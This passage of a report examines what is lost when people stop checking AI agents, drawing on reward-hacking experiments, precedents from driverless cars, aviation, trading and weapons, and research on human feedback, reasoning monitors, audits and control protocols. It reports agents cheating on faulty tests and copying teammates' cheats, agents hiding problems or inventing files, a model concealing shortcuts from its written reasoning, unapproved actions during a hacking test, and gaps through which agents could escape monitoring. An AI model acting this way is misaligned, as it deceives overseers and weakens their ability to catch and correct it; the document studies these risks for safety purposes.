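Errors can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete.

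Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
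| None | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Merely telling lone agents that code passing the tests would count as accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message. Another is that a teammate's code shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied cheats even after those were rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. So an AI reviewer can block a bad action and still leave an example for other agents to copy. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might help, but Vaid did not test this.

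Early warnings worked best. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test while the cheat was still unlabelled, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater whose code its neighbours could see. No code was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, it was only 12% by then. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

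Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new agent may therefore limit how far cheating spreads.

GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 80% of the agents, and every problem included a test that agents could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Outside these experiments, OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports the broader finding, since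 it lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes.

### Why many small delegations may not average out

A company might accept a 1% failure rate on small tasks because failures should average out over thousands of them. If 10,000 tasks fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the total will rarely fall outside the range from 80 to 120. But if the failures of any two tasks have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n tasks with failure rate p is

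√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a month and each task has a 1% chance of failing, the company can expect an average of 100 failures a month. The standard deviation is about 10 if the failures are independent, but a correlation of only 0.01 between tasks raises it to about 100. A bad month could then bring 300 failures, more than the company's reviewers and backups can handle. Adding tasks does not solve this, because the failure rate would still vary by about one percentage point however many tasks there were. Agents that run on the same model or read the same files are likely to have correlated failures.

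When errors spread between agents, the average number of errors rises. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time when alone, testing them one by one would predict about one cheater. There is a 69% chance that at least one of them cheats at the start. If they share a record, an automatic check accepts that cheat, and 94% of the team then cheats, the expected number of cheaters is about ten. Splitting the agents into four teams with separate records would reduce it to about four, without more human checks.

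## Tasks where removing the human has already been tried

In driving, aviation, finance, cyber defence and warfare, machines already make some decisions without waiting for a person. Some of these systems have saved many lives, and others did great damage while people tried to stop them. The machine often replaced a person who did the task rather than one who checked it, so these cases don't apply directly to AI agents. But they provide years of results from real use, which research on agents mostly lacks.

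### Driverless cars

The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human figures from police records, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The comparison excludes freeways.

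| Crashes in which anyone was hurt | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

About 3 crashes involved a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

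Waymo's staff produced these figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have reached a similar result with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). In the two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and hit another vehicle from behind only twice. This helps explain why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car can do little to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

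The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

The comparison has several limits. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car can beat the average without matching a sober, attentive driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries. None of the cities has much snow. Deaths are too rare to judge separately, because 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes at the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data.

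The results may not apply to other companies either. Waymo's former rival Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for Cruise, because only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to the US regulator. Its results fit the pattern at intersections, but the mix of crash types doesn't show how often crashes happen.

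Safer cars could also lead to more driving, and the extra miles would add crashes. If a driverless mile causes 18% as many injury crashes as a human-driven one, driverless cars reduce the total only if more than 18% of their miles replace human driving. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this doesn't follow from its figures, because the increase needed depends on how much human driving the driverless cars replace.

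Waymo removed the driver but kept people in other roles. In a confusing situation, the car can request information from a remote worker, and the company reviews the evidence for each new software version before releasing it. Most cars on sale with driving automation still need a person who watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that people's attention flags during this monotonous supervision and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

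### Who controls an aircraft in its last seconds

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of deaths in F-16 fighters happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force therefore fitted F-16s with Auto-GCAS, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, unless the pilot overrides it. It doesn't wait for approval because a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn can't give it.

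Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These are the manufacturer's counts, and some of the pilots might have recovered in time without the system, though others almost certainly would not have, such as a student who was unconscious as his aircraft dived. Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the system entered service. If real emergencies resemble those tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560.

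The system succeeds largely because of when it acts. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, interviewed and surveyed 15 test pilots. During development, test pilots had flown towards the ground and rated their anxiety as the time left to avoid it shrank. Engineers used the ratings to set the system to act when 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots said that it never acted before they would have, so it doesn't interfere with low flying. A pilot who hasn't reacted by then is unlikely to, so letting the system take control gives up very little human judgment.

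Passenger aircraft carry a system that warns of collisions, but the pilots have to carry out its instructions. The systems on two approaching aircraft communicate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in Germany. As Learmount recounts, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within seven seconds. Their collision system then told them to climb. They kept descending, and the controller repeated the order. The 757's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

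If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed below it, as the controller intended. The controller's order was fatal because the Tupolev's crew followed it over their automatic system's instruction, while the 757's crew obeyed the coordinated instruction from theirs. Following the automatic system is safest when everyone does it, which requires a clear rule about whether its instructions or the controller's take priority. After the crash, FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported the position of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that the system's instructions take precedence over almost everything except avoiding the ground.

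The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest evidence against removing the human. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings. Whenever the pilots used a switch to raise the nose, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 the same fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Its crew cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but at high speed the backup hand wheel was too stiff to turn. The two crashes killed 346 people.

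The pilots had the authority to overrule the machine but lacked the knowledge and time to do it well. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so Lion Air's crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down. People could still be a working fallback, since another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, switched off the motor and landed safely. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than a pilot can pull.

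### Markets that move faster than traders

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, traced this "flash crash" partly to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. Other programs then began trading contracts rapidly with each other, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster.

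An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause worked by breaking the loop between the programs and giving buyers time to return, since five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a market. Individual shares had no equivalent pause, and some went on to trade for as little as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but few other fields can undo actions this way.

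Trading firms need their own limits on automated trading. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where an old function began sending large numbers of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these were not formal alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff did respond, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers.

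At that speed, the delay while people investigate can be the largest cost in the inequality. A program that blocked all orders once losses passed $10 million could have stopped the damage in about a minute, even if no one knew the cause. Knight had position limits, but it had not connected them to anything that could stop the orders.

Automatic halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the rule closed the market. It did so on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. A halt can fail if the people or programs it restrains can predict it and gain by acting first.

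### Patching before attackers arrive

Software makers publish patches to repair security flaws, but attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes per task on average.

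A committee that takes a week to approve each patch gives attackers that week to use the flaw, but a patch can also break the systems it protects. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Companies can avoid failures on that scale by installing patches quickly but not everywhere at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, a patch has a 1% chance of breaking them all, and each broken computer costs $500. The expected cost of installing the patch everywhere immediately is $50,000. If the company first tries it on 100 computers for an hour, and any fault would show up in that trial, the expected cost falls to $500. If an attack would cost $5 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening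 each hour, the hour's delay costs about $5,000, so the trial is worthwhile. Waiting a day for a person's approval would cost about $120,000, more than the approval could save.

If attackers become faster and the hourly chance of attack exceeds about 1%, even the one-hour trial does more harm than good. A temporary measure, such as disconnecting the vulnerable service, may then be better than waiting or patching without a trial.

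### Weapons and the value of delay

The military case for removing people is strongest in close defence. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about 30 seconds, so a ship's crew may have too little time to approve each shot. Navies therefore use guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches on that mode. The target is usually a fast object coming straight at the ship, which is easier to recognise than a combatant in a town.

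Even this narrow task can go wrong. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews were trained to trust the software. The crews were nominally a human check, but they added little independent judgment.

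Delay is much more valuable in a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting from clouds.

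Petrov did not control any missiles, and other people might have stopped a launch if he had reported the warning as real. He also described his decision as close to a coin toss, so one good outcome can't show how often people would catch false alarms. Arithmetic provides a stronger argument for delay. If false alarms happen once in 10 years and real attacks once in 1,000, about 99% of alarms are false. An automatic response would nearly always start a war by mistake, and nobody could undo it. Waiting a few minutes may bring evidence from a second kind of sensor.

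Supporters of faster systems reply that a country which waits could lose its ability to retaliate, which would tempt an enemy to strike first. But a country can protect that ability without a fast launch. Submarines, for example, are hard to destroy, so their owners can wait out an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system served a similar purpose by helping a surviving crew order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Such automation can give leaders more time, although a fault could be catastrophic.

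Some governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but there are few binding rules. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Neither statement provides for inspections, and a leader who has only minutes to decide whether to accept a machine's assessment may have little real control over the decision.

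Rules on other autonomous weapons are looser. The general laws of war apply, but no treaty specifically on these weapons is in force. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person approves a mission and its limits rather than each target. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

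### Do general-purpose agents meet the same conditions?

Where removing the person worked, the task had clear limits, feedback was quick and accurate, engineers knew the main ways the system could fail, and there was a safe fallback. Clear limits are not enough without the other conditions. MCAS and Knight's software also had bounded tasks, but MCAS repeatedly acted on a false reading and Knight's software had no automatic stop.

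Auto-GCAS performs one manoeuvre, and Waymo has added cities gradually, but a general-purpose agent accepts almost any request and can combine its tools in ways that nobody has tested. Companies can narrow its task by restricting its permissions, which is more reliable than describing the limits in words. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, with no network access, comes fairly close to having a narrow task, but the same agent with access to a company's mail, passwords and live database does not.

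Feedback on driving is fast because a crash is hard to miss, and fairly reliable because the law requires companies to report it and the car can't give a misleading account of it. Software tests give agents similarly fast feedback, but agents sometimes cheat on tests, and the Replit agent wrongly reported that its deletion was irreversible. Feedback on advice, research or negotiation may take months. Rare disasters are even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks, a company would need about three million comparable tasks without one. Even after hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo still has too little data to judge deaths separately.

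Engineers can also list most of the ways a fighter might hit the ground and test Auto-GCAS on them repeatedly, and terrain doesn't adapt to the system. AI agents are harder to test this way because attackers look for cases the designers missed, and an agent with misaligned aims could do so too. New models may also fail in new ways, so a good record with last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's. Waymo's totals combine many software versions, but the problem is milder there because every version does the same job.

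A driverless car can usually pull over, and an exchange can stop trading. Stopping an agent is often just as safe, for example before it deletes customer records. But stopping it halfway through moving those records to a new database could leave both copies unusable unless someone has prepared a way to reverse the move. No fallback can take back a sent email or a published password. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the fallback. A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it, whereas the futures exchange's pause worked even though the selling program had no instruction to stop.

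## What alignment and control methods need from people

Removing human checks on AI agents also weakens other safeguards that rely on the people doing the checking. Developers train later models on these people's approvals and corrections, use them to learn where a model fails, and need someone to act when a safeguard raises an alarm. When Waymo removed the drivers from its cars, its engineers could still learn about the cars' mistakes from sensors and crash reports, but much of the information about AI agents' mistakes comes from the people who check them. How much the other safeguards weaken depends on how much of the checkers' work AI can take over.

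### Training on human ratings

Developers teach most language models to behave well partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare several answers to the same request and choose the best one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer answers that are confident but wrong to ones that are hesitant but correct, this training rewards the wrong answers.

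AI can do most of the rating. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and an AI model rates answers against them. People still have to choose the principles and check that the AI rater applies them as intended. Without that check, developers can't tell whether a model behaves better or has only learned which faults the AI rater misses. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the economic shift towards AI feedback makes human ratings a less reliable way to correct a model that has gone wrong.

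### How careless approvals become a training signal

Approvals that people give during ordinary work can also affect training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they finish and how rarely users object. A tired user approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers want careful approval but don't measure how careful it was.

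Suppose a coding agent finishes a task but notices that one of its changes might break something else. It can mention the risk in its summary or leave it out. The approval rates below are illustrative.

| | Agent mentions the problem | Agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer approves | 80% | 50% |
| Careless reviewer approves | 70% | 90% |

An attentive reviewer often finds a problem that the agent's summary leaves out, while a careless one mostly responds to how finished the summary sounds. If a share t of reviews are careless, a summary that mentions the problem is approved with probability 0.8 − 0.1t, and one that omits it with probability 0.5 + 0.4t. These are equal at t = 0.6, so once more than 60% of reviews are careless, training rewards the agent for hiding problems. Later summaries then contain fewer warnings, which gives reviewers less reason to read closely, so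 t rises further.

Nobody has measured this whole loop, but there is evidence that training exploits raters' mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither case shows that these outputs made people check less carefully afterwards, which would complete the loop.

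Developers can weaken the loop by checking approvals against a separate measure, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If 80% of the reviews in the example are careless, hiding the problem wins approval 82% of the time and mentioning it 72%. Suppose an approval counts as +1 in training, and a careful auditor who finds a hidden problem changes it to −1. If the auditor always finds the problem, auditing about 6% of approvals is enough to give honesty a higher average reward. If the auditor finds it only half the time, the company has to audit about 12%. Careful human audits of a small share of approvals can therefore protect a much larger amount of training data, as long as people keep doing them.

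Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. If its writing became more confident or easier to skim, for example, that would be a sign that the agent had adapted to weak checking. An agent that can predict what its user won't inspect could also put a problem there. They cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach.

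### Combining human and AI raters

People may still judge some cases better than AI raters that are more accurate on average. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters used web searches to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater judged every sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched the most common one. The researchers' method for combining AI and human ratings kept the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62%. Otherwise, it used the majority verdict of several people, whom the researchers had not selected for skill at checking facts.

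| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority verdict) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Combined | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Combined, with people seeing evidence the AI rater had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The AI rater was better overall than people, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people in that situation usually made decisions worse. This combination succeeded by dividing the sentences between people and AI, so people could not overturn the verdicts the AI rater was surest of.

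But for the same reason, people never corrected the AI rater's confident mistakes. Based on the published figures, it got about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences wrong, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors that remain under the best combined method. If an AI rater is confidently wrong about something important, or deliberately misreports its confidence, this method would not send the case to people.

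The type of help also mattered. People who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided people on sentences the AI rater had judged correctly (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse on those it had got wrong. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better where it was right, but worse than unaided people where it was wrong. These effects changed with practice. In a later round, raters working alone averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and search results and quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. A company relying on such a method would have to keep testing it as its raters and models change.

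Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better at almost everything. First, people may have different weaknesses from AI systems, which would make a mixed team harder to fool. Second, people are the source of information about what people value, and their values change. Third, AI raters may become able to scheme, and institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people.

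One objection to the argument from values is that an AI system able to predict what a panel of people would decide might use its predictions instead of convening the panel. This could replace most of the panel's work, but someone would still have to compare the predictions with the panel's real decisions, especially on new kinds of question. People would then supply a few carefully considered judgments instead of a steady stream of ratings.

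### Oversight as the gap widens

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. This works only if the person can spot a bad argument more easily than a wrong answer.

The evidence that AI help improves people's judgment of AI output is mixed. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate as one form of help. It didn't help people when the AI rater was right or hurt them when the rater was wrong, perhaps because they ignored the debate. Earlier studies they cite found that debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. They also describe CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in other models' output. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

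People may already have little room to contribute. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) extended this work beyond fact-checking and found that a simple combination of human and AI judgments was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than AI alone. People were right and the AI system wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 points, and the simple combination gained less than a twentieth of that. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining judgments improves accuracy only if people and AI make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which of them to believe. These results suggest that the second condition is mainly what is missing.

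AI can also take the judge's place. In *nested* oversight, people trust a weak model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this would work in four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They measured the gap in skill in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten games in eleven, their model predicted that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of social deception, 10.0% in finding sabotage hidden in code and 9.4% in a war game. The predicted rates fell as the gap grew.

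The games are simplified and the figures come from fitted curves, so the results are a poor forecast for any real system. Still, they suggest that the choice of task matters a great deal and that looking for deliberate sabotage is among the tasks where a weaker overseer does worst. Nested oversight also depends on people at its first step. If they wrongly trust the weakest model, that mistake affects every later judgment.

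### Reading a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat before the cheating happens, and AI monitors can read far more of this reasoning than people can. People are still needed to check that the reasoning reflects what the model does, and to keep training from making it a less reliable guide to the model's behavior.

A model's written reasoning was never a complete record of how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy (2025) asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, apparently because they leaned towards "yes" and found reasons afterwards. This happened at a rate as high as 13% for one production model but 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. On that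 evidence, the better models' reasoning was usually informative.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

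An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could measure the damage because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. A developer who skipped that comparison and left an AI monitor to read the reasoning would have seen only the apparent improvement.

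Some models may also be able to control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Reading the model's reasoning could not have exposed this gap, because someone first had to think of the test.

### Audits and the discovery of incidents

An audit reviews AI systems' past activity to find problems that nobody noticed at the time. AI can do nearly all the reading. After finding a fourth case in which a Claude model had entered real outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five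 minutes on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read those 9.2 million.

People mattered more in deciding where to look. Anthropic's earlier search, which also used an AI agent, found the first three cases but missed a set of transcripts in which the models could reach the internet. Staff found that set while collecting material for METR, and it contained the fourth case, from January 2026. That discovery led to the larger search, which found no further cases of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a Claude model was searching for misbehaviour by other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

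Outside auditors add independence, but often can't show others what they saw. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them, but readers have to trust its judgment on the rest. An AI auditor would not solve this problem, because the public would have to trust both the auditor and the company that ran it.

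### Evaluation before release

Developers test a model before release to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. AI can write test cases, run them and grade the results. People decide which dangers to test for and whether a good result means the model is safe.

That judgment is hard because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and because training can improve scores without improving behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, or to tell easily whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. If AI systems write, take and grade the tests, and people see only the final scores, nobody may notice when the scores no longer show how the systems behave.

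Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

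METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, even if nothing else about them changes.

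People can also notice dangers that a test was not designed to measure. AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with a task that involved retrieving hidden data. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A score based only on whether the model retrieved the data would not have recorded these actions.

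### Control methods and scarce attention

Control methods have to work even if a model is misaligned, so they need some source of judgment that the model can't corrupt. Developers usually rely on a small number of people and a weaker AI model that they have more reason to trust. The trusted model monitors everything it can, and people review what it flags. Human attention is the scarce resource, so control methods are largely ways of deciding what people should review.

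Suppose a company's staff can inspect 500 actions a day, and its trusted model flags 1% of its agents' actions. The table shows what happens when the agents' work grows tenfold.

| Actions by agents each day | Flagged actions | Share of flagged actions that people inspect | Share of all actions that people inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% |

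The company can hire more people, let the trusted model decide more cases alone, or flag only the most suspicious actions and miss more of the dangerous ones. Better ranking helps most, because 500 inspections catch far more dangerous actions if those actions are near the top of the list.

As agents take more actions, staff who inspect a fixed number at random can still estimate how often agents misbehave, but they can stop almost none of the individual failures. If staff inspect 500 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of actions are bad, whether the agents took 100,000 actions that day or a million. At a rate of 0.6%, a million actions would include 6,000 bad ones, and inspecting 500 random actions would catch only about three of them on average.

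The trusted model can judge only what reaches it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for signs of misalignment. OpenAI gave Rein and Kaufman access to its code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They concluded that several weaknesses in the system could have let agents avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

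*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that about 99.2% of internal activity in Codex was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agents running on OpenAI's stronger models through its API, the estimate was between 75% and 94%, with considerable uncertainty. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the testers have not verified this, and it now monitors every training run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Two people with time and wide access found gaps that routine monitoring had missed, which suggests some human attention is better spent testing a monitoring system than reading its alerts.

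### Correction and shutdown

A perfectly corrigible system always lets people correct it or shut it down, but someone still has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough and have the authority to act. When AISI's agents misbehaved on the live internet, staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing, but three days had passed before they noticed, so a faster off switch would have saved at most an hour.

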